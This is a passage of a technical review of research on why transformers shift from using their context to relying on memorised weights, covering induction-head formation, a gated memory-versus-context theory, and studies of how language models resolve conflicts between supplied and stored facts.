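
| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect on the peak, and a similar rate of decline |
| More numbers to represent each token | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More classes | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images per class | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
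| Skew exponent of 1 | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Skew exponent of 2 | Never appeared |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | No decline during the experiment |
| Strong L2 regularisation | Declined again |

The number of classes affected in-context learning more than the amount of data did. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160. Moderate skew in class frequencies slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Networks trained with a Zipf exponent of 1 could use both their context and their weights for a while, so the "sweet spot" that Chan and colleagues found may depend on when training stops.

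L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that training favours small weights. It preserved in-context learning, but the networks then memorised few or no labels. Singh and colleagues infer that copying from the context needs smaller weights than storing labels. They compare the result with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and, after much more training, switches to a general solution. Regularisation can encourage that switch, but here it prevented the networks from switching from in-context learning to memorisation.

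The penalty worked when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the image encoder or only to the feed-forward layers, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and other studies have identified them as a store of facts. In-context learning therefore seems to fade because memory in the weights grows, rather than because attention decays on its own.

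The two strategies may compete for space in the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the network. Longer lists slowed the decline in context use, but they might also have made it easier to learn from context. To check, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on sequences that could be solved only from context and others on sequences that could be solved only from memory. Longer lists consistently helped memory but not context, so the decline probably slowed because there was less interference between the strategies. This fits Chen and colleagues' result with a larger image encoder, which favoured memory without giving the transformer longer lists.

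### How an induction head forms

The steps of an induction head take place in different layers. Suppose a network reads character X with label 25, character Y with label 24, then X again as the query:

- **Layer 1:** a previous-token head makes each label attend to the image before it, so the position of label 25 also carries information about X.
- **Layer 2:** the induction head matches the query to that position and copies label 25 to the output.

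*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked the formation of these circuits to a sudden change in how small transformers use their context. The change appeared in every model except the one with a single layer, as expected, because the circuit needs two layers.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated why induction heads form suddenly. They trained two-layer networks on sequences with randomly assigned labels, so memorising labels could not help. The networks quickly learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, but for a long time they chose at random and were right half the time. Their accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The networks also did well with characters and pairs of labels they had never seen in training.

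Reddy had already tracked activity inside a similar network as it learned, which shows which changes happen together but not which ones cause the sudden jump. Singh and colleagues instead held chosen parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training. They identified three components that develop smoothly and may interact to produce the jump. One copies the label to the output, which earlier researchers had often assumed was easy.

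*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* supports this account. It describes a small transformer using 19 quantities. Three of them grew much larger than the rest and together formed an induction head. The network learned slightly faster when training could change only those three.

Induction heads can also be redundant. Singh and colleagues' networks had eight heads in layer 2, and many of them became induction heads. Disabling the strongest one reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, even though that head on its own achieved 98% accuracy. If disabling a head has little effect, this may only mean that other heads can do the same job.

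### What replaces the induction head

In January 2025, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* still described it as an open question why a general solution fades after it emerges. Later that year, Singh and colleagues traced the change in their two-layer transformer, which had no feed-forward layers and was trained on 12,800 classes. Each training sequence consisted of two labelled characters and a query from one of their two classes.

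They tracked the change with the swapped-label conflict test, which they call "Flip". The test compares only the network's scores for the two labels in the context. An accuracy of 1 means the network always follows the context, and 0 means it always gives the label from training. Accuracy rose early in training and later fell to 0. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted from the context towards the training labels.

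By the end of training, the network used context-constrained in-weights learning, the hybrid strategy of picking a remembered label from those in the context. When the context didn't include the correct label, the network gave that label only 0.08% of the time, against a chance level of 0.008%.

The hybrid uses almost the same layer 2 as the induction head. What changes is layer 1, where each label stops attending to the image before it and attends to itself:

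| | In-context learning | Context-constrained in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| In layer 1, each label attends to | The image before it | Itself |
| The label's position then carries | Information about that image | Probably a typical image of the label's class |
| In layer 2, the query attends to | The label with the most similar image | The label with the most similar image |
| Answer when labels are swapped | The label in the context | The label from training |

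Suppose training has tied X to label 24 and Y to 25, but the context reads "X: 25; Y: 24" and the query is X. At first, layer 1 puts information about X at the position of label 25, so layer 2 matches the query to that position and the model outputs 25. After the switch, the position of label 24 carries information about a typical X, regardless of the image next to it, so layer 2 matches the query there and the model outputs 24. Singh and colleagues could not verify directly that label positions carry information about typical images, but this would explain why layer 2 can stay the same.

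The researchers tested the role of each layer by combining weights from different stages of training. When they put layer 2 from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as before, except at the very beginning of training. When they instead kept layer 1 from a particular stage and used later versions of layer 2, the network still behaved as it had at that stage.

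Singh and colleagues also removed layer 1's influence on the finished network, one route at a time. They used sequences in which the context contained the correct label beside the wrong character:

| Influence of layer 1 that they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Its direct contribution to the output | 98.5% |
| Its contribution to layer 2's queries | 95.4% |
| Its contribution to layer 2's values | 59.3% |
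| Its contribution to layer 2's keys | 57.5% |
| *Chance* | *50%* |

Layer 2 takes its keys and values from the label positions, so layer 1 matters mainly because it prepares those positions. The hybrid doesn't require this preparation, since a one-layer network can also learn it. Layer 1's involvement therefore suggests that the hybrid reuses the structure of the induction head.

The network also has a weak form of plain recall. With every attention head disabled, it still ranked the correct label above the other one on 62% of trials. Removing this recall route but keeping the heads reduced accuracy by only two points.

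It is less clear how so few heads can store 12,800 associations. On average, each head directs about 80% of its attention to the correct label. Making attention more selective improved the answers when only one head was active, but often made them worse when all eight were. The heads may store overlapping sets of associations and correct each other's errors, though Singh and colleagues describe their evidence for this as preliminary.

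### Why the losing strategy appears at all

In-context learning appears before the hybrid that eventually takes over. Singh and colleagues found that this happens because in-context learning can share a layer with the developing hybrid.

A network trained on sequences with randomly assigned labels, which only in-context learning could solve, struggled to learn at all. It learned quickly when given layer 2 as it was at the end of another network's training on ordinary sequences. In-context learning had also emerged quickly in the ordinary training, where it was not the only solution.

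That borrowed layer 2 might have kept traces of an earlier period of in-context learning. For a stricter test, Singh and colleagues took layer 2 from a network trained on sequences that only the hybrid could solve. It still helped, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. After that, it had probably become too specialised.

Singh and colleagues also trained networks on sequences suited to the hybrid strategy, then switched them to ordinary ones. In-context learning appeared for a while if the switch came early, but not if the hybrid had already fully formed. In-context learning can therefore emerge only if the hybrid develops slowly enough to leave time for it. This helps explain why it never appeared with only 1,600 classes of five images each, which are easier to memorise. The researchers use the business term "coopetition" to describe how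 the two strategies share one layer and compete for another.

The hybrid can develop without in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues prevented labels from attending to the previous image, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed almost as usual. In-context learning also does not depend on lucky starting weights. When they disabled the three layer-1 heads that had supported it and trained again from the same starting weights, it appeared only slightly later.

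Memory can also come first. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* studies pairs of tokens, where a network can memorise each common token's usual partner. It learns these partners early and then makes few errors on common pairs, so they no longer contribute to learning from context. Let r be the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and v the share of the remaining queries for which the context gives an unusual partner. Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to roughly this fraction of its former size:

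r + (1 − r)·v

If both shares are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, so the induction head forms much more slowly. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large, which is one way burstiness helps. Singh and colleagues saw the opposite order, probably because labels for 12,800 classes of varied drawings are harder to store than one partner per token.

### A small model of the competition

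Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a simple loss function. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

loss = (E_context + μ) · E_hybrid + α·‖a⊗d‖²

The two errors are:

- E_context = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²
- E_hybrid = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

Here a, b, c and d are lists of numbers that gradient descent adjusts, and the starred versions are their targets. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the result.

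- **a** represents layer 1 when it serves in-context learning, and **d** represents layer 1 when it serves the hybrid.
- **b and c** represent parts of layer 2, which both strategies use.
- **Each error** falls to zero only when all three parts of that strategy are right. The pull on a towards its target is proportional to how well b and c already match theirs, which is why learning starts slowly. Once b and c are right, they help a and d alike.
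- **Multiplying the errors** means that progress on either strategy lowers the loss, as in the real task.
- **μ** is a small handicap for in-context learning. Even when E_context is zero, the first bracket is still μ, so the loss can fall further if E_hybrid falls.
- **α·‖a⊗d‖²** penalises the network for keeping both a and d, because layer 1 cannot fully serve both strategies.

In the simulation, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. Both μ and α were 0.1. Once b and c began to match their targets, a quickly followed, and E_context fell almost to zero. The pull on d is multiplied by E_context + μ, so it became weak but did not vanish. As d slowly approached its target, E_hybrid fell. E_context is multiplied by E_hybrid in the loss, so the pull keeping a in place weakened, and the penalty drove a back to zero.

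With μ at zero, learning a removes the pull on d altogether. The penalty then eliminates d, and in-context learning persists.

The model assumes that in-context learning has a handicap and that layer 1 cannot serve both strategies, so it explains neither. But in the simulation, the hybrid briefly got worse just as in-context learning formed, which led Singh and colleagues to look again at the transformer's loss on the hybrid test. They found a similar dip in performance that they had not noticed before, though they do not fully understand its cause.

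### Making the use of context last

According to the model, in-context learning should persist if it is learned faster than the hybrid and is no less accurate in the end. It may end up less accurate because the query and the matching image in the context are usually different drawings. Attention never puts all its weight on one item, and an imperfect match leaves more weight on the wrong one. The hybrid instead compares the query with stored information about the label, which stays the same across sequences.

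Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. They still used 20 drawings of each character across the training data, so the labels were no easier to memorise. In-context learning persisted, and by the end of training the network followed the context on every Flip trial. In-context learning also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer trained this way. This evidence is weaker, because without the identical images, in-context learning in that transformer had only partly faded by the end of the experiment.

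Exact copies also helped in-context learning emerge in Bratulić and colleagues' experiments. Text often contains exact copies, so they could help language models retain in-context learning, although what follows a repeated word is much less predictable than the labels in these experiments.

The way a network gains its layers may also matter. Kapl and colleagues found that in-context learning rose and then declined in grown and looped transformers, as it did in ordinary ones, but more of it remained. In a grown language model with 3 billion parameters, they traced ten of the twelve strongest induction heads back to two heads that had formed before the model first expanded. They suggest that copying early circuits may make those circuits harder to displace, but have not tested this directly.

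### Unfamiliar tokens and deliberate forgetting

A model can keep using context for familiar words while losing the ability to use it for unfamiliar ones. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied this in MultiBERTs, a set of small language models trained on books and Wikipedia. In the sentence "The dog is happy", a model can recognise "dog" as a noun from stored knowledge of the word or from its position. To isolate the use of position, the researchers replaced the embeddings of "dog" and "happy" with random numbers.

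Anand and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a word's part of speech from the model's internal activity. For words given random embeddings, the classifier's accuracy rose early in the model's training, then fell to chance. They call the lost ability to use context for such words structural in-context learning, and report that it also faded in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

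The failure with new random embeddings may have a different cause from the fading that Singh and colleagues studied. Every embedding is random at the start of training, so a new random one resembles the others. Later, the embeddings contain a lot of information about their words, and a random one is unlike anything the network usually processes. In Anand and colleagues' artificial tasks, networks often continued to use the context for familiar tokens after they had failed completely with random ones. L2 regularisation did not solve the problem.

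Resetting the embeddings during training can keep a network using context. In a method called active forgetting, the training program replaces all embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals, every 1,000 steps in this experiment. The network can't rely on what it has stored about a token, and it continues to receive random embeddings as input throughout training. Networks trained this way handled unseen tokens almost perfectly, but they stopped relying on memory even for common tokens.

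Anand and colleagues therefore reset the embeddings only during the first part of training and then let them develop normally. The networks could still handle unseen tokens, and they also memorised common ones. Networks trained without resets on the same highly skewed data had failed on rare tokens. Changing how long the resets continued gave some control over the balance between using context and memorising, but stopping them too early did not always preserve the use of context.

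A similar method worked on an already trained model. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps. At each step, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings, and afterwards restored the original ones. The model became much better at completing a simple syllogism that contained an unseen token, whereas it remained poor at this after ordinary fine-tuning. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and have not tried the method in large-scale pre-training.

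### Evidence from large language models

Large language models both remember facts and use their context, so they have not lost in-context learning altogether, but it could still be fading slowly. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models in 2023, but they suggested that the decline might come late because text has a large vocabulary and a skewed distribution, both of which delayed it in their experiments. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks weights much as L2 regularisation does. But they often train small models for longer than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run, and longer training caused the decline in the experiments.

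Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, provide evidence against a general decline in the use of context. They examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters at eight points during pre-training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and their strength then levelled off or fell slightly. But the models' accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt kept rising until the end of training.

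Part of the explanation is that many heads in Kapl and colleagues' models began as induction heads and later became task heads, which mattered more for learning from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples about as little as disabling random heads. A language model can therefore get better at using examples while an induction head weakens. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, however, the same circuit's change of function meant that the network stopped following the context.

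Rising accuracy on prompts with examples does not show that a model would follow its context when the context conflicts with what it learned in training. The examples may only activate what the model already knows. In that case, better memory would raise its score even if the model became less likely to accept a new answer from the prompt.

Comparing a model's predictions early and late in a text has a similar weakness, because the difference depends partly on how well the model predicts the first tokens, as it does with the grown and looped models.

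A more direct test would repeat conflict questions throughout a long pre-training run and compare facts that appear often in the data with facts that appear rarely. None of these studies ran such a test on a large language model. Anand and colleagues came closest with the much smaller MultiBERTs. They gave the models sentences such as "The happy is dog", in which a word's position conflicts with its usual part of speech. As training continued, the models relied less on position and more on the word itself. In normal sentences, the benefit of context also faded sooner for common words than for rare ones.

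## A model that chooses between memory and context

Repetition, skew and long training may all act through one rule: a network relies on whichever source, weights or context, gives the smaller error on the current input. Bryan Chan and colleagues, who ran the Kaitlyn experiment, built a mathematical theory on this rule in the same paper. They are not the Chan, Santoro and colleagues who ran the 2022 Omniglot experiments. The theory explains why a network comes to use its weights for common items but keeps using the context for rare ones. It works less well when the two sources share parts of the network or are equally accurate.

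### A gate between two predictors

The model has two parts that learn separately. The memory predictor g sees only the query x and keeps a separate estimate for each item. The context predictor h uses the labels in the context. Writing x̃ for the query together with its context, the model's prediction is:

f(x̃) = α(x̃)·g(x) + (1 − α(x̃))·h(x̃)

The gate α lies between 0 and 1. In the ideal version, it is 1 when memory's expected error on new data is no larger than the context's, and 0 otherwise. Each input has its own α, so one model can answer from memory about a common item and from the context about a rare one.

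Each training example is new to the network when it arrives, so the loss on it before any update can stand in for the expected error on new data, which the network cannot observe during training. Chan and colleagues prove that a gate trained on these losses by ordinary gradient methods does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed choice in hindsight, which for each input is the predictor with the smaller total loss.

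The proof depends on inputs recurring. The extra loss from learning the gate grows in proportion to √(K·N), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of distinct ones. If no sequence repeats, K equals N and the average extra loss per example need not shrink as N grows. Omniglot sequences almost never repeat, so a real gate would have to generalise from similar inputs, which an appendix to the paper assumes it can do.

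### Working out the two errors

Memory improves with practice. For an item with C possible labels that the network has seen N times, the memory predictor's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most about:

((C − 1)/2) · ln N / N

The best possible loss is zero if the item always has the same label. With ten labels, the formula gives 1.04 after 10 sightings, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000.

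The context predictor averages the labels in the context, with more weight on similar items, as attention does. It also reserves a small probability ε for every label, which keeps the loss finite. Its loss doesn't depend on how often the network has seen the item, but on how many of the L labels in the context are irrelevant, meaning different from the right answer. If k labels are irrelevant, the loss is at most:

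−ln((1 − εC)·(L − k)/L + ε)

This is the loss of a predictor that weighs all the examples equally. With eight examples (one of them irrelevant), ten labels and ε = 0.001, the loss is −ln(0.99 × 7/8 + 0.001), or about 0.14. Memory's bound falls to this after about 160 sightings.

Matching the query to similar examples lowers the context's loss, but the theory limits how sharply the predictor can discriminate. Under the limit that Chan and colleagues use in their plot, a relevant example can count for at most 7.4 times as much as an irrelevant one. This leaves an error floor, and the crossing point depends heavily on how close to the floor the predictor gets:

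| Irrelevant labels out of eight | Context loss with the sharpest matching | Context loss with equal weights | Sightings before memory overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 160 to 1,140 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 63 to 550 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 19 to 185 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because they use the leading term of an upper bound for memory. The estimator behind that bound does better on an item that always has the same label. After N sightings, it gives that label a probability of (N + 0.5)/(N + 5), and its loss falls below 0.14 at the 29th. A gate that compares running totals would switch later, because memory's total includes its early errors. With the context's loss fixed at 0.14, it would switch after about 140 sightings.

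### Rare items, common items and noise

N is counted separately for each item, so common items cross over first. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the hundredth most common item needs a hundred times as much training as the most common one to reach the same count. At any point in training, the network should answer from memory for items above some frequency and from the context for the rest. That threshold falls as training continues. If the context always contains something irrelevant and the labels are reliable, the network eventually answers from memory for every item, and its use of context fades.

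Noise can delay or prevent the crossing from context to memory. When an item looks different each time, the model has to see it more often to memorise its label. This fits the earlier finding that varied drawings lead models to rely more on context.

Label noise can favour either memory or context. If an item has two possible labels and shows the less usual one with probability p, a network that always gives the usual label is wrong with probability p. If the label in the context and the correct answer vary independently, a network that copies the label from the context is wrong whenever the two differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With p at 0.1, memory is wrong 10% of the time and copying 18%. But if the context and the answer always show the same label, copying is never wrong. The wrong labels that Bratulić and colleagues introduced were shared between context and answer in this way,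 and so were the multiple labels in the experiments of Chan, Santoro and colleagues. Both increased the use of context.

### Tests on artificial data and Omniglot

Chan and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer transformer, using ten artificial classes. Five common classes supplied 90% of the queries, and five rare ones supplied the rest. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, made by adding noise to a pattern typical of its class. The context held one labelled example, which came from the query's class in 90% of sequences.

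To estimate the two errors, they trained two more transformers, one only on sequences with a relevant example and one only on sequences without one. They then tested the main network on conflicts between memory and context by shifting the labels in relevant contexts.

With a small training set, the network followed the shifted labels. As the set grew towards a million examples, it returned to the labels from training, first for common classes and later for rare ones. At intermediate sizes, it used memory for common classes and context for rare ones. The switch came roughly when the memory-only network had caught up with the context-only one.

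Other variations mostly agreed with the theory. Doubling the noise in the items kept the network using its context at every training set size. Raising the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 delayed the point at which the network stopped using its context, but didn't prevent it. A recurrent network showed similar trends, although recurrent networks had usually failed on the longer Omniglot sequences. The researchers also trained the gated model itself, and its gate moved towards memory as the error from using memory fell below the error from using context.

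In the Omniglot experiment, 20 characters were common and 1,603 were rare, and each context contained two examples. The network never used the context for common characters. It used the context for rare ones at first, then gradually stopped. The difference comes from how often each character appeared as the query. A common character had appeared about 200 times after about 200 updates, while a rare one took 100,000 updates to reach that number.

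One Omniglot result contradicts the theory. With very noisy images, the memory-only network never did better than the context-only one, yet the main transformer stopped using context as the training set grew.

### Eight questions for Gemini Nano

The Kaitlyn experiment was meant to show the same competition in a real language model. Four of its eight questions used ordinary names and real cities, and four used invented strings. After fine-tuning, the model answered each question alone and then after a sentence placing the person in the imaginary city of Kjheergg:

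| Person | City in training | Answer without a context | Answer after "lives in Kjheergg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | Buenos Aires | Kjheergg |
| Liz | London | London | Kjheergg |
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | Kingston | Kingston |
| Wiesa | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kjee |
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | Lkkl | Kxxh |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | Bratislava | Kjheergg |
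| Mmojkr | Nwops | Milwaukee | Kjheergg |

Before fine-tuning, the model followed the prompt all eight times. Afterwards, it did so four times, and two of those answers were about people whose cities it had failed to learn. For the six people whose cities it had learned, it gave the memorised city twice, followed the prompt twice and produced a garbled word twice.

The probabilities vary just as widely. For Kaitlyn, the model gave Kingston about 89% and Kjheergg 8%. For Benjamin, it gave Kjheergg 96% and Buenos Aires less than one in a hundred billion. Without a context, it gave both trained cities probabilities near 100%. If memory was equally good in both cases, it is unclear why a gate that compares errors would treat them differently.

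The choice of imaginary city also mattered. When the prompt named Toronto, the model nearly always followed the prompt, with Wiesa as the exception. "Kjee" and "Kxxh" look like failed attempts to copy an unfamiliar string, so fine-tuning may have weakened copying as well as strengthened memory. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated questions could have separated the two effects. The experiment shows that memorised answers can override a prompt, but with eight items and one small model, it gives little evidence about when they will.

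### Stored facts against supplied facts

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. When each document described a person only once, the models learned the facts but could not use information in the context. When each document described a person twice in different words, the models learned to do both, and followed the context whenever it contradicted what they had memorised.

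When the researchers replaced 1% of the facts in the first description with wrong ones and left the second unchanged, the networks still favoured the context early in training but later favoured memory. The gate should produce this shift, because copying from the first description is now wrong 1% of the time and a well-practised memory can be more accurate.

The effect also depended on frequency. With 1% errors and a Zipf distribution, the networks came to rely on memory for the most common 5% of people but continued to follow the context for the rarest 5%. They sometimes followed the context even for rare people whose details they could recall without it.

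Kim and colleagues also asked Pythia models conflict questions at successive stages of pre-training. The models favoured the context at first but gradually came to favour memory, the largest most strongly. By the end, the 6.9-billion-parameter model gave the answer from memory to 87% of conflict questions and the answer from the context to 5%. The models remained good throughout at using a context about unfamiliar things, so a language model can come to favour memory over context without losing the ability to use context.

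Training a model to follow instructions can undo this shift. After such training, the same Pythia model gave the stored answer 18% of the time and the one supplied in the context 78%. But measuring only before and after training can miss changes in between. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that reliance on context first rises during instruction fine-tuning and then falls, even as scores on standard benchmarks keep improving.

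In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 across six kinds of fact), partly because small models often haven't memorised the answer. Some couldn't name the author of a single book even without a false statement in the prompt.

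In 17 of the 31 models, memory prevailed over context more often for countries that people mention more. The effect disappeared in Qwen3's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first, which fits the theory well, is that Qwen3 may have seen even obscure countries often enough for frequency to stop mattering, since it trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. The second is that the frequency estimates, which came from general text, don't match Qwen3's training data.

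Other results are harder to derive from error rates. Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model. Later training lowered that share by 13 points on average in Qwen3, but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. The theory allows for such differences because the gate can depend on the whole input, but it doesn't predict them.

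Commercial models usually accept a contradiction if nothing else in the prompt favours memory. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, after a sentence with a false answer. Four of the models followed the sentence at least 94% of the time, however well known the subject was. Resistance appeared when the conversation already contained the model's own answer:

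| Model | Followed the false sentence, obscure subjects | Followed it, well-known subjects | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% | 71% |

The first two columns come from conversations in which the model had already answered. For the last column, Jeripity Venkata used a sample of 100 questions and showed the false sentence with a warning that it might contain errors. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. However, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so in many of these cases the false sentence did not conflict with a correct answer from memory.

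Instructions were less effective in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). GPT-5.2, told to rely only on its own knowledge, scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge. The score fell to 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, but only to 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. The questions had more than one defensible answer and the model was given whole passages, both of which probably made the alternative more persuasive than a single false sentence. The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, wasn't fully effective either. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it.

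Facts that change over time pose a problem for the theory, which predicts that models should rely more on context for these facts because conflicting versions in the training data make memory less reliable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that context had less influence on models' answers about changeable facts, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. However, the questions in that study concerned stable facts, for which the number of edits is a poor measure of whether the answer has changed.

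### What the theory leaves out

The theory gives each predictor its own parameters, while in Singh and colleagues' transformer the two strategies shared circuits. This difference matters for items the network has never seen, because memory has no information about them and the gate should always choose the context. But when Kim and colleagues introduced 1% errors and made all people equally common, accuracy on contexts about new people fell to 31.5% by the end of training. With a Zipf distribution it was 84.0%, presumably because rare people kept the copying circuits in use. A gate between independent predictors can explain why a model stops using the context for familiar items, but not why the context predictor itself gets worse.

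The theory also leaves out the difficulty of learning to use a context, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Its worked example assumes that the context predictor is ready from the start, whereas real networks have to build one. In the small transformer studied in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, learning concentrated on four quantities, three of which built the context circuit and one the memory. Learning to use the context can be so difficult that a network doesn't do it at all. When only one of four examples in the context was relevant, even Chan and colleagues' "context-only" network memorised labels instead.

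In the theory, the memory predictor learns from every example, even when the gate doesn't use its prediction. But in a real network, successful copying from context slows memorising. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents. When more of the documents were on the question's topic, the models became better at using helpful documents, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by false ones. Useful context in training can therefore reduce what the weights hold, as well as how often the model relies on what they hold.

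Besides supplying a rival answer, memory seems to help a model read a context about familiar things. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia passages and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions about the altered passages, although each passage still contained everything needed to answer them. When the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the original passage. A gate that mixes two finished answers does not account for the help that familiarity seems to give in reading the context.

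When memory and context can each solve every training example, small differences that are hard to measure decide which one the model uses. Chan and colleagues trained networks for millions of steps on sequences that always contained a relevant example. The networks kept using context on artificial data, but on Omniglot their use of context weakened, though it did not disappear. The artificial contexts held only a relevant example, while half of each Omniglot context was irrelevant, which may have made copying harder to learn. Chan and colleagues suggest that when some training sequences have no relevant example, a gate that treats similar inputs alike might favour memory even where both sources work, because memory is the only option for some similar inputs. Kim and colleagues' results with error-free biographies suggest the opposite. Their networks could predict the first description of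 a person only from memory, yet they preferred context for the second, where both sources worked.

Predicting such cases with the theory would require knowing how well the best context predictor could do. Chan and colleagues estimate this by training a network only on relevant contexts, but that network sometimes memorises instead, and its error then doesn't measure how well it could have predicted from context.

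## Task variety, simplicity and a changing environment

A network that trains on many tasks of one kind can memorise the training tasks, or it can learn a general procedure for any task of that kind. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which of these two strategies a transformer follows at each point in training. They used artificial tasks for which researchers can calculate exactly how well an ideal memory and an ideal use of the context would predict. Most of the experiments concern whole tasks instead of single items such as a character or a person.

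### Two ways to predict the next ball

In the simplest of these tasks, the experimenters create a number of urns, each with its own random mix of coloured balls. For each training sequence, they pick an urn and draw balls from it, putting each ball back. The network has to predict the next colour without being told which urn the balls come from.

Suppose there are two colours and only two training urns, one 90% red and the other 20% red. A memorising predictor has stored these two figures and averages them, weighting each by the probability that its urn produced the balls drawn so far. A generalising predictor uses only the number of balls of each colour drawn so far. If n of the t balls were red and there are K colours, it gives red a probability of (n + 1)/(t + K).

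| Balls so far | Memorising: chance of red next | Generalising: chance of red next |
|---|---|---|
| Three red | 89% | 80% |
| Five red, five blue | 24% | 50% |

Three red balls almost certainly came from the 90% urn, so the memorising predictor is closer to the truth. Five of each colour would suggest a new urn that is about half red, but the memorising predictor has no such urn in its list, so it predicts as if the balls came from the 20% one. Every training sequence comes from an urn on the list, so memorising gives the lower loss in training.

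Both predictors need the context. The memorising one uses it to recognise the task and takes the details from the weights, much as context-constrained in-weights learning uses the context to narrow down a remembered label. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) shows that recognition is quick, because the number of balls needed to recognise an urn grows only with the logarithm of the number of urns. The counting rule improves more slowly, with an excess loss of about (K − 1)/(2t).

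### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a set of eight hidden numbers. Each example had eight inputs and one output, which was the sum of each input times its corresponding hidden number, plus noise. The network saw up to 16 examples of a task and predicted the output each time. The general procedure here is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone.

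With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With many more, it came close to ridge regression and could solve tasks it had never seen, though its training loss was slightly higher. Raventós and colleagues then added training sequences without adding tasks. This moved the network towards memorising when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. Weight decay lowered this task diversity threshold, while extra layers or longer token vectors raised it.

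Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree. Some of their networks generalised throughout 100,000 steps of training on 256 or 512 regression tasks. These networks kept getting closer to ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor faster, so Wurgaft and colleagues expect them to memorise eventually. These results don't show what a larger network would do with 32,768 tasks.

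### Loss against complexity

If memorising gives a lower training loss, it is not obvious why a network would ever generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that networks start with a preference for simple strategies, which evidence from training can gradually overcome. They treat the strategies as two hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule, which combines an initial preference with evidence. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is:

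η = γ·N^(1−α)·(L_G − L_M) − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

- **N** is the number of training steps.
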